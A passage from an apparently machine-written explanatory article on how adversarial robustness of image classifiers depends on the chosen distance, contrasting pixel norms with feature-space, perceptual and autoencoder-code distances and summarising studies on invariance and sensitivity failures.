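# Measuring distance in feature space or input space when defining robustness to perturbations

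## Why does robustness need a distance, and where can it be measured?

A machine-learning model is robust when its output stays stable under small changes to its input, called perturbations. An image classifier that labels a photograph "dog" should still do so after a little sensor noise, a slight change of lighting, or an edit meant to make the label wrong. An input perturbed on purpose to make the model err is an adversarial example, and these remain easy to produce. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered pictures without moving any pixel by more than 4/255 of its range (about 1.6 per cent). In 38 per cent of cases, this made a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, answer that an object from a different picture was present and that the object actually shown was not.

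Before anyone can test a model for robustness, or train for it, they have to decide which changes to an input count as small. Brightening every pixel of a photograph by one shade goes unnoticed, but repainting a few dozen well-chosen pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. The usual approach is to choose a distance d(x, x′) between inputs and a limit ε on that distance. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) define robustness for any distance: a classifier f is ε-robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. The same classifier may pass with one distance and fail with another. According to *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026), nearly all definitions of robustness assume that adjacent inputs should receive adjacent predictions, but this assumption does not specify which inputs are adjacent.

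### The perturbation set and the worst case

The distance and the limit together fix the perturbation set, which holds all the changed versions of x on which the model has to keep its answer:

S(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε }

*Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) informally describes the perturbation set as the examples that count as equivalent to x. The formula is meant to capture this idea, but the set it defines can be too small or too large. If the set is too small, it leaves out harmless changes, and the model may change its answer on them although the correct answer is the same (a sensitivity failure). If it is too large, it includes changes that alter the correct answer, and a model that meets the requirement will keep an answer that has become wrong (an invariance failure).

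Given S(x), one can ask how badly the model does at its worst point. A loss function L scores each output against the correct label y, with high values for bad mistakes, and the worst-case loss at x is the largest value of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this quantity into a training objective. With θ for the model's adjustable weights, it reads:

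minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of max { L(f_θ(x′), y) : x′ in S(x) }

This is adversarial training. For each training example, an inner search looks for the perturbed version with the highest loss, and an outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the version the search found. The usual inner search is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input by a short step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then moves the result back into S(x) if it falls outside. Mądry and colleagues let S(x) be the images in which no pixel's value differs from its value in x by more than a fixed amount. They left more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity to future research.

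Models are trained on worst-case changes rather than just random noise because a worst-case change can move a model's score much further. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for photograph classifiers, holds 150,528 numbers. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of them, with every weight equal to 0.001 or −0.001. Random changes of plus or minus 4/255 mostly cancel, and typically move the score by about 0.006. An adversary who gives each change the same sign as its weight moves the score by about 2.4, nearly 400 times as much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the general rule that the largest possible shift equals the per-pixel limit times the sum of the absolute weights. This shift grows with the number of pixels even when the limit stays tiny.

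For real networks, unlike weighted sums, the inner search finds only an approximate maximum. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss and gives no guarantee, as Brau and colleagues point out. Its results have to be measured, usually by robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the stated distance. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four adversarially trained classifiers of ImageNet photographs. The best of them, Swin-L, classifies 79.7 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 63.9 per cent under a 100-step gradient attack with a per-pixel limit of 4/255, and to 62.3 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. The small difference between the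 two attacks illustrates why a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, since a better search may still succeed. These robust accuracies also apply to only one distance measure (the norm) and one limit (the radius), both of which Zhao treats as part of what a robustness claim specifies.

### Smoothness

The perturbation set has a hard edge: changes up to ε count and larger ones do not. A related requirement has no edge. Smoothness, in the sense relevant here, means that the model's output changes by no more than a fixed amount per unit of input distance:

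‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ K · d(x, x′) for all x and x′

This is a Lipschitz condition with constant K. F is the model's scores, one per class. The final label cannot satisfy the condition because it jumps wherever one class overtakes another.

A known K gives a guarantee that adversarial training cannot. Suppose the top class's score exceeds the runner-up's by m, and both inputs and scores use ordinary straight-line distance. Brau and colleagues state a theorem that no perturbation of size up to m/(√2 · K) can then change the label. With K = 1 and m = 0.6, the label is safe up to a distance of about 0.42. The guarantee covers only the label's stability, so a model that is confidently wrong at x will stay wrong throughout the same neighbourhood.

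Smoothness alone is also easy to satisfy, since a model that gives the same output for every input has K = 0. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, rule this out by requiring a feature to vary across the dataset as well as change little when an input is perturbed. Like Brau and colleagues, they leave the choice of distance open.

### Pixels, features and codes

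The simplest choices for d are pixel norms, which use only the differences between corresponding pixels. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and L-infinity is the largest absolute difference. Both are quick to compute and easy to reproduce, which helps explain their popularity, but *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes their relation to human perception as "not straightforward".

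An alternative is to measure the distance between descriptions of the inputs. A feature map φ produces such a description by turning an input into a list of numbers. It may be fixed, such as the average brightness of an image, or learned, such as the activations in one layer of a neural network. One way to learn a feature map is to train an autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) used codes of ten numbers for images of handwritten characters with 784 pixels each.

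Any feature map yields a feature distance:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

The feature distance has most of the properties of a metric: it is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third input never makes it shorter. But two different images can be at distance zero, however different they look, if φ gives them the same description. Mathematicians call such a distance a pseudometric. It is a metric only if φ is injective, meaning that distinct inputs always get distinct descriptions, and a map that compresses usually isn't injective.

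The defect has practical effects. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) started with a damaged copy of an image, or pure noise, and altered it step by step to minimize its measured distance from the original. When they started from noise, two measures built on maps that discard a lot of information failed badly to recover the original. A third, built on the image classifier VGG, recovered most of it but left visible blemishes. VGG discards information at every layer. In their own measure, they fixed this by counting the raw image as one more layer of features, which makes the map injective.

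A feature distance also makes one kind of smoothness easy to get. Suppose a model consists of a feature map φ followed by a classifier whose output changes by at most K₁ per unit of change in the features. The model is then smooth in the feature distance, with constant K₁, for any φ. It is also smooth in a pixel norm if φ changes by at most K₂ per unit of pixel change, and the combined constant is then at most K₁ · K₂. Garg and colleagues use this reasoning when they propose finding robust features first and then putting a reasonably smooth classifier on top. But if K₂ is huge, a tiny pixel change can change the features enough to flip the model's answer, even when the model is smooth in feature space.

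### A four-pixel example

In an image of four pixels in a row, with 1 for white and 0 for black, the pattern [1,0,1,0] is a fine stripe. Shifting it by one pixel gives [0,1,0,1], which most people would call the same pattern. The image [1,1,0,0] is a different pattern, with a white half next to a black half.

In L2, the stripe and its shifted copy differ at all four pixels, so they are √4 = 2 apart. The stripe and the half-and-half image differ at only two, so they are √2, or about 1.41, apart. The different pattern is therefore nearer to the stripe than the shifted copy is. With ε = 1.5, the stripe's perturbation set contains the half-and-half image but not the shifted stripe. Training on this set would push a model towards an invariance failure on the half-and-half image and do nothing to prevent a sensitivity failure on the shifted stripe. In L-infinity, both images are the same distance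 from the stripe, since the largest difference at any pixel is 1 in both cases.

We can also describe each image by two features, the mean and the standard deviation of its pixels. All three images have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so every feature distance among them is zero. The shifted stripe is now as close to the original stripe as it should be, but the half-and-half image is just as close. All six ways of arranging two white and two black pixels have the same features, so a model that is smooth in this distance has to give all six the same output.

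| Distance from [1,0,1,0] | to [0,1,0,1], the shifted stripe | to [1,1,0,0], half and half |
|---|---|---|
| L2 on pixels | 2 | 1.41 |
| L-infinity on pixels | 1 | 1 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean, standard deviation and pixels | 2 | 1.41 |
| Number of black–white changes between neighbours | 0 | 2 |
| Number of changes and pixels | 2 | 2.45 |

The lower rows show attempted repairs. Adding the raw pixels to the features, as Ding and colleagues do, turns the pseudometric into a metric, but here it also restores the wrong ranking, because the mean and standard deviation contribute nothing. A better feature is the number of times the colour changes from one pixel to the next, which is three for both striped images and one for the half-and-half image. This feature ranks the pair correctly, with or without the pixels added. But choosing it required prior knowledge that fineness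 matters and position does not. The feature would be useless for a task such as checking whether a printed stripe is in the right place, because the model would have to detect the shift.

Some summary statistics are less crude than those in the toy example. Ding and colleagues averaged each VGG filter's response over the whole image, which gave 1,475 numbers. For a wide variety of textures, new images with matching averages looked much like the original. These averages also ignore where things are, but people do roughly the same when they look at grass or pebbles.

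### Two strategies, and three questions that separate them

Researchers who want something better than a pixel norm have followed two strategies. Some measure distance in feature space. They choose a feature map, often an encoder or the layers of a classifier, and call a perturbation small if it changes the features only slightly. Others keep the distance on the inputs and look for a perceptual metric, built to match human judgements of similarity and tested against them.

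The boundary between the two is not sharp. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, start from a "true perceptual distance", which is how different two images appear to people. This is hard to compute or optimise against, so they substitute a neural network. The metric they use, LPIPS, compares the normalised activations of an image classifier. They define it as ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, so this perceptual metric is mathematically a feature distance. It is more useful to ask three independent questions: what task the features were learned on, whether anyone has checked the distance against human judgements, and where the search for perturbations takes place.

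The training task decides which differences the features preserve. A classifier's features must keep the information that separates its classes but may drop the rest. An autoencoder's code must keep whatever lowers the reconstruction error, so if that error is a pixel norm, the pixel norm still influences distances in feature space. The features may also come from the network under attack. Laidlaw and colleagues tried both this and a separate network. When a model is trained against perturbations measured in its own features, the set of allowed perturbations shifts as its weights change.

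Researchers can check a distance against human perception by showing people pairs of inputs and comparing their answers with the computed distances. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for seven types of perturbation and found that LPIPS tracked the answers well. A feature distance can be useful without this check, for example when the features encode something that engineers know to be irrelevant to the task, but then there is no basis for calling it perceptual. Robustness in a pixel norm also does not align a model's judgements with human ones. Reznik and colleagues designed images to make pairs of robust classifiers disagree. On these images, 17 other robust classifiers matched a person's choice 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3 per cent of the time.

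The place of the search matters most with autoencoders, because an autoencoder allows two different perturbation sets. With enc for the encoder and dec for the decoder, they are:

- { x′ : ‖enc(x′) − enc(x)‖ ≤ ε }, every possible input whose code is close to the code of x
- { dec(z) : ‖z − enc(x)‖ ≤ ε }, only the images that the decoder produces from nearby codes

Stutz and colleagues searched the decoder's outputs and found meaningful changes, such as a handwritten 8 losing its tail, whereas an unrestricted search in pixel space produced patterns that looked like random noise. A change that stays among the inputs a generative model can produce is called an on-manifold perturbation. A nearby code does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same, so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class. Wong and Kolter also search a generator's outputs, but their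 generator takes the original image as well as the code, and it learns what a perturbation looks like from pairs of clean and perturbed examples.

The four-pixel images show how much the two sets can differ. If the code is the mean and standard deviation and ε is zero, the set of all inputs with the same code as the stripe contains six patterns. The decoder receives only the pair (0.5, 0.5), so it returns the same image for all six. Its set therefore contains only that image, which may not be the stripe.

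## What goes wrong when distance is measured pixel by pixel?

Most research on adversarial examples measures perturbations with pixel norms, often out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) still describes L2, L-infinity and L1 (the sum of the absolute pixel differences) as the usual defaults.

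With a pixel norm, the perturbation set is a ball around the original image. This ball leaves out shifts and recolourings that don't change what the image shows, and it can contain images of something else.

### Harmless changes outside the ball, harmful ones inside

A slight rotation or shift can change almost every pixel value in an image. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) measures these changes in two pairs of 32-by-32 colour images from earlier work. A person sees the same dog in both images of one pair and the same horse in both images of the other, but a neural network classified the altered dog as a cat and the altered horse as a truck. In each pair, at least 3,010 of the image's 3,072 numbers had changed. The largest change was at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the usual L-infinity limit for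 images of this size is 8/255, or about 0.03. Recolouring can also cause large changes, since repainting a pure red car pure blue changes the red and blue values of its pixels by the full range.

A bigger ball doesn't solve the problem. No pixel value is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey, so an L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains a uniformly grey image. If the ball were large enough to include the altered dog, the model would also have to answer "dog" for plain grey.

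Even much smaller balls contain images that people misread. Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 participants in total, one study each for the L2 norm, the L-infinity norm and the L0 norm, which counts the changed pixels. Participants chose among ten labels. In each study, one group labelled unaltered images, a second labelled images perturbed to fool a neural network, and a third labelled images perturbed by about the same distance to fool people as well.

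| Norm and distance | Images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy when the perturbation targets the network | Accuracy when it targets people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4–5% of pixels | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | Small photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | Small photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The low scores for digits and for photographs probably have different causes. A researcher edited the digits by hand, and people mislabelled them with an average confidence of 4.19 out of 5, which suggests they clearly saw another digit. With the photographs, average confidence fell from more than 4 to about 3, so many of the pictures may have become hard to make out. The L-infinity limit of 0.1 is also more than three times the usual 8/255, and Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people.

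Even unedited images of different classes can be close together in pixel space. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 that differ at only 63 of 784 pixels. Under each of the L0, L1 and L2 distances, some pairs of different digits are closer together than a digit is to a noisy copy of itself.

### Why no radius prevents both kinds of failure

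Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the two kinds of failure with a labelling oracle O. The oracle is a function that returns the true class of any input, or ⊥ if the input belongs to no class. For handwritten digits it stands for human judgement, and ⊥ is the answer for an unreadable scribble. Suppose a model f classifies x correctly, so that f(x) = O(x). A perturbed input x* with d(x, x*) ≤ ε is then

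- a sensitivity failure if f(x*) ≠ f(x)
- an invariance failure if f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥

The condition for a sensitivity failure leaves out the oracle, on the assumption that no change within ε alters the true class. If a change within ε does turn a 3 into a 5, a model that correctly changes its answer counts as having failed. Invariance failures also need the distance limit, because without it any 3 that the model mistakes for an 8 would be an invariance failure for every 8 in the dataset.

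The right radius for an image depends on how far away the nearest change of class is:

ε*(x) = min { d(x, x′) : O(x′) is a class other than O(x) }

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input of x's class is nearer to x than every input outside that class:

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x)

Pixel norms are not aligned in this sense. Take an image x for which the condition fails. Let x₂ be the nearest image of another class, and let x₁ be an image of x's own class that is at least as far away as x₂. What goes wrong depends on the radius:

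- If ε < ε*(x), the ball contains neither x₁ nor x₂. Training on the ball places no requirement on x₁, so the model may get this harmless variant wrong.
- If ε ≥ ε*(x), the ball contains x₂. A model that keeps its answer throughout the ball gives x₂ the same label as x, which is wrong.

In the earlier four-pixel example, for instance, no L2 ball around the stripe can contain its shifted copy without also containing the half-and-half image.

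When the radius is too small, a model may still classify x₁ correctly, but when it is too large, any model that meets the requirement must misclassify x₂. This is a reason to prefer a small radius when in doubt. The value of ε*(x) also differs between images, so a single limit for a whole dataset can be too small for some images and too large for others. Sharif and colleagues consider setting a separate limit for each image, which could prevent the invariance failures but would still leave x₁ outside the ball.

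Tramèr and colleagues give an example in which replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A model that is robust to every change of that size will therefore miss the pineapple. They expect the same problem in any dataset with small objects, since covering one up changes the image only slightly in L2.

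### Changing a digit without changing the model's answer

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether robust models exhibit invariance failures on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to be robust to large norm-bounded perturbations.

The algorithm for L0 copied strokes from other digits. To alter an 8, it took training images of other digits and rotated, shifted, sheared and resized them. It picked the version that differed from the 8 at the fewest pixels, grouped the differing pixels into clusters, and tried copying only some of the clusters into the 8. A generative network then scored how plausible each candidate was as a digit. The clustering and scoring halved the number of changed pixels on average, and the successful edits changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

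For L-infinity, a simpler algorithm blended the original with a digit of another class as far as the per-pixel limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the edited digits mixed with unaltered ones. An edit counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the labellers agreed on a label other than the original.

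| Edit | Share of images for which people switched label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The jump from 26 to 88 per cent for the handmade edits probably has to do with contrast. With a limit of 0.3, an editor can dim a white stroke only to 0.7 and draw a new stroke on the black background no brighter than 0.3, so the old stroke is still much brighter. With a limit of 0.4, these values become 0.6 and 0.4, and the two strokes look nearly alike.

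Tramèr and colleagues then ran several models on the successful edits. On the L0 edits, a model with no defence gave the same new label as people 80 per cent of the time, while five models with defences did so 27 to 58 per cent of the time. On the automated L-infinity edits at 0.3, the undefended model agreed with people on 33 per cent. A model adversarially trained at that limit agreed on none, although its robust accuracy, measured in the usual way, was 92 per cent. The 33 per cent is only 7 of 21 images, but in a larger comparison of models they trained with limits from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people also fell as the training limit rose.

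Even models trained with limits below 0.1 did worse on these edits than the undefended model, although the edits lay far outside the balls used in training. Robustness to ordinary attacks does not extend so far beyond the training limit. A model trained at 0.3 had 92 per cent robust accuracy at 0.3 and only 7 per cent at 0.4. With a cautious radius, the trade-off argument no longer implies that invariance failures must occur, but they still occurred on MNIST.

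Some models come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a given radius can change their answer. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. On their 100 automated edits at that radius, the model gave the original label 96 per cent of the time. Its label matched people's on 63 per cent of these edits (the paper's introduction gives 60) and on 12 per cent of the handmade ones. The remaining 37 and 88 per cent are the edits for which people changed their label. Because the model almost never changed its answer, how often it matched people's labels depended on how often the researchers had managed to change the digit. The proof is valid, but the unchanged label is wrong for many of these images.

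All these models classify 99 per cent of unaltered digits correctly, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem. Tramèr and colleagues explain it with a made-up task in which the true class z is +1 or −1. One feature, x₁, equals z/2 and determines the class. Another, x₂, equals z or −z and is almost unrelated to the class in general, but in a tidied-up dataset it might match z 95 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses only x₂ is then 95 per cent accurate on that dataset, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. Yet a change of slightly more than 0.5 to x₁ reverses the true class. Training for robustness at a radius of 0.99 therefore favours a model that relies on x₂ and ignores x₁.

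In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may correspond to x₂. It has little to do with being an 8, but it predicts 8s fairly well in this dataset and is robust to noise of size 0.4. One remedy is to rotate and shift the training digits, which makes such accidental patterns less reliable. This brought the models closer to people's judgements, but those trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than the undefended model.

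### Do robust models of photographs show the same trade-off?

The MNIST limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are roughly ten times the usual limit for photographs. The result therefore carries over to photographs only if a perturbation within that smaller limit can change an image's class.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) treats L-infinity changes of 8/255 as imperceptible on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. At 16/255, some perturbed images look partly like another class, and at 32/255 many have changed class. Raising the limit in standard adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1 to 64.9 per cent. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss to contradictory training labels. For example, a frog altered within 16/255 can look partly like a deer but is still labelled "frog".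 Their method lets the model's prediction shift partly towards the new class. The drop in accuracy fits their explanation, but this evidence is indirect because stronger attacks also make training harder in other ways.

Later work found that even perturbations of 8/255 can change an image's class. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a robust accuracy of 73.7 per cent, a record at the time. Attacks fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked images, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because too few labellers could still recognise the original class. For 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the human labellers gave the same wrong label as the classifier.

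That makes about 280 images, or nearly 3 per cent of the test set, for which the distance to the nearest change of class appears to be no more than 8/255. The true number may well be higher, because the attacks searched for images that would fool one particular model, not people. The standard benchmark counts the model's answers on these images as errors, even though people agree with those answers. To reach a perfect score, a model would have to keep the original labels, and doing so would be an invariance failure. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.5 per cent. Three labellers from the team itself are a weak basis for exact figures, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a similar effect at 8/255 on CIFAR-100. In an informal check, a lecture audience chose from a short list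 of the 100 classes and agreed with the attack's target label.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and searched for images that a CIFAR-10 network would assign to a given class with more than 90 per cent confidence. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which these images varied. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust networks, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. By this measure, robust networks are much more selective than ordinary ones, but still far less selective than people.

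This is compatible with the MNIST result because the two experiments examined different regions. Salvatore and colleagues looked at images reached by starting from noise, whereas the MNIST edits were close to real digits. The 90 per cent threshold also complicates the comparison because it is stricter for robust networks than for ordinary ones. Robust networks are typically only 60 to 70 per cent confident even on photographs they classify correctly.

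Reznik and colleagues tested class boundaries directly, using images that make robust classifiers disagree. Each of their four main classifiers matched individual participants on 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the images designed to make it disagree with another, whereas the majority view of other participants matched them on 85.0 to 86.8 per cent. The design puts the average near 50 per cent, since participants chose between two labels and each classifier of the pair had picked a different one, so the useful finding is that none of the four was clearly better than the rest. But all the models compared were robust ones, and the images came from a generator, not from small changes to photographs, so the experiment can't show whether robust training caused the mismatch. Testing that would require editing photographs so that they change class within 8/255 and including an undefended model in the comparison.

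### How hard is it to build a better distance?

Since misalignment causes the trade-off, an aligned distance would remove it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a classifier that matches the oracle on every input, because either can be turned into the other.

With an aligned distance, we can classify every new input correctly by storing one labelled example of each class and returning the label of the nearest one. By the definition of alignment, an input is always nearer to the stored example from its own class than to any other stored example.

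If we have a perfect classifier f, we can define d(x, x′) as 0 when f(x) = f(x′) and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned because inputs of the same class are at distance 0 and inputs of different classes are at distance 1.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that we cannot in general hope to have a distance that is aligned with human perception. Addepalli and colleagues go further and cite the result as a reason to keep working with pixel norms, since finding such a distance would be as hard as reproducing human labels. But the proof uses an extreme definition of alignment, which requires every picture of a dog, of any breed and in any pose, to be closer to a given dog than any picture of a wolf. If the distance is 0 between images with the same label and 1 otherwise, the perturbation set of one dog photograph contains all images of dogs, and robustness just means classifying every dog correctly,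 which is the original task.

A metric that only has to identify imperceptible changes must meet a much weaker requirement, which is that for some limit ε, d(x, x′) ≤ ε exactly when people cannot tell x′ from x. Beyond that limit, the metric may rank images in any order, so it doesn't yield a classifier. A new photograph of a dog is visibly different from every stored example, and the nearest example under the metric could be a truck. Classifying by imperceptible differences alone would require a nearly identical stored example for every possible input. The proof therefore does not show that such a metric is impossible.

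The modest metric is still misaligned. Its perturbation sets contain no changes of class, so they never force an invariance failure, but they leave out the repainted car and every other harmless change that people can see. A designer can try to include more of these changes without reaching another class, since the proof rules out only including all of them.

Pixel norms do not match how noticeable a perturbation is to people. Sen and colleagues asked people to increase a perturbation step by step until they could just notice it, and analysed the answers of 42 participants on three photographs. Two of the perturbations to a picture of a cat changed the red value of 288 pixels by the same amount a, one in pixels scattered at random and the other in pixels around the eyes. Every pixel norm gives both perturbations the same size for a given a, so if any norm matched perception, people would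 notice both at the same a. The median a at which people just noticed the change was 62 for the scattered pixels and 37 for the eyes, on a scale of 0 to 255.

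## How can distance be measured in the codes of an autoencoder?

An autoencoder's code is too short to record every pixel, so training tends to produce codes that capture what varies most between images, such as the slant of a handwritten letter or the thickness of its strokes. A small change to the code should then alter the image in one of these ways instead of adding random noise. Perturbation sets defined by distance between codes can therefore include visible but harmless changes that fall outside any ball in pixel space small enough to exclude harmful ones.

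### Three sets built from codes

An ordinary autoencoder gives two perturbation sets for an image x. The code-distance set holds every image whose code is within ε of enc(x), and the decoded set holds only the images that the decoder produces from codes in that range. A third set, the conditional set, uses a generator g, which receives the image x as well as a code z:

{ g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

Suppose an image has two pixels, its code is their mean, and the decoder sets both pixels to that mean. The image (0.6, 0.4) has the code 0.5. With ε = 0.1, its code-distance set contains every image with a mean between 0.4 and 0.6, including (1, 0), which looks very different. Its decoded set contains only the uniform images from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6), so it leaves out the original. If g adds z to both pixels, the conditional set runs from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.5), and the two pixels still differ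 by 0.2 in every image.

To search the code-distance set, an attacker changes pixels and checks the code. No simple formula moves an image back into this set after it has left, but the attacker can subtract a penalty from the loss:

maximise L(f(x′), y) − λ · max(0, ‖enc(x′) − enc(x)‖ − ε)

and raise λ until the result meets the limit. If the classifier sees only the code, this search is unnecessary. A classifier that keeps its answer for all codes within ε of enc(x) also keeps it for every image in the code-distance set. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) converts such a guarantee into pixel terms. If the encoder moves the code by at most K per unit of pixel distance, a safe code radius R implies a safe pixel radius of at least R/K. A small code change can still correspond to a large pixel change, a problem that Qian, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Speeding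 up Adversarial Training in Latent Spaces*, also faced when they perturbed a classifier's final scores instead of its input.

The decoded set is simpler to search. The attacker adds a small shift ζ to the code enc(x) and improves ζ by projected gradient descent, backpropagating through both the classifier and the decoder. The same search works for the conditional set, with g in place of the decoder.

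A decoded search starts from the reconstruction dec(enc(x)), which may already differ from x. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) avoids this by adding only the difference between two decoded images to x. In the two-pixel example, this gives exactly the conditional set.

An attack can search in one space and measure distance in another. In *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, Čermák and Adam (2021) perturbed the activations halfway through a decoder, which produced changes such as a longer beak or a green tint. But they minimised the distance between the finished images, using either L2 or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far brightness has to move to turn one image into the other.

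### Attacking and training with decoded images

Stutz and colleagues used decoded sets to test a common explanation of adversarial examples. Realistic images occupy a thin, curved part of the space of all pixel arrays, called the data manifold. The explanation is that pixel attacks work by pushing images off this manifold, where the model had no training examples.

Testing this requires knowing where the manifold is. Stutz and colleagues therefore created FONTS, a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The program that draws the letters is a perfect decoder, and the code consists of the letter, the typeface and the settings of the transformation. They had to learn the manifold for three other datasets, EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CelebA (faces, which the models classified as male or female). For each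 class, they trained a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder with an extra network that learns to tell decoded images from real ones, which pushes the decoder to produce realistic images. The reconstruction error was the sum of absolute pixel differences, so a pixel norm still influenced the codes.

They first ran an ordinary L-infinity attack with a limit of 0.3 and looked for the point on the manifold nearest to each adversarial image. On FONTS, this was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. This makes sense if a well-trained model has a similarly low loss everywhere on the manifold, since the loss then rises fastest in a direction that leads away from the manifold.

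For EMNIST, they approximated the manifold near each image by a flat surface through 50 neighbouring images, and again found that attacks left the surface almost at a right angle. This is weaker evidence, because random noise would give nearly the same result. On average, a 50-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space captures 6 per cent of a random perturbation's squared length, so about 97 per cent of the perturbation's length remains as distance from the surface.

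Stutz and colleagues then searched the decoded sets, changing each number in the code by at most 0.3. Adversarial examples existed there too, but were much harder to find. On FONTS, they were shifted or rotated letters. With learned decoders, the changes included bolder strokes and, in one case, the removal of a pullover's collar. Some decoded images, including most of the adversarial faces, were not realistic.

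On-manifold adversarial training uses these images in the usual training objective:

minimise over θ the average of max { L(f_θ(dec(enc(x) + ζ)), y) : ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η }

On FONTS, this lowered the error on ordinary test images considerably, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the learned decoders were less accurate. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, searching only over shifts, shears, scales and rotations restored the benefit without any autoencoder. Engineers who already know which changes are harmless may therefore do better to use those changes directly than to learn an imperfect code.

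On-manifold training did not make the models robust to pixel attacks. The success rate of these attacks hardly depended on a model's test error, but it fell when models were trained on pixel perturbations. Training on both kinds of perturbation gave a lower test error than training on pixel perturbations alone, but less robustness to pixel attacks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially the same as ordinary accuracy, because an on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have appeared in the test set.

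The benefit also depended on having a separate decoder for each class. When Stutz and colleagues trained one VAE-GAN on all classes together, some perturbations crossed into another class even with a limit of 0.1. Training still gave these images their original label, which also happens when a pixel ball is too large. Test error on FONTS and EMNIST was slightly higher than with ordinary training.

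### Are on-manifold attacks strong?

Two papers from 2022 disagree about how much damage an attacker can do without leaving the manifold. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found that such attacks do little damage. They trained a network to tell whether a curve in a 60-by-60 image crosses itself. A program drew each curve from a code of 1,200 numbers and computed the correct label, so the researchers knew the manifold exactly and could recheck the label after every perturbation.

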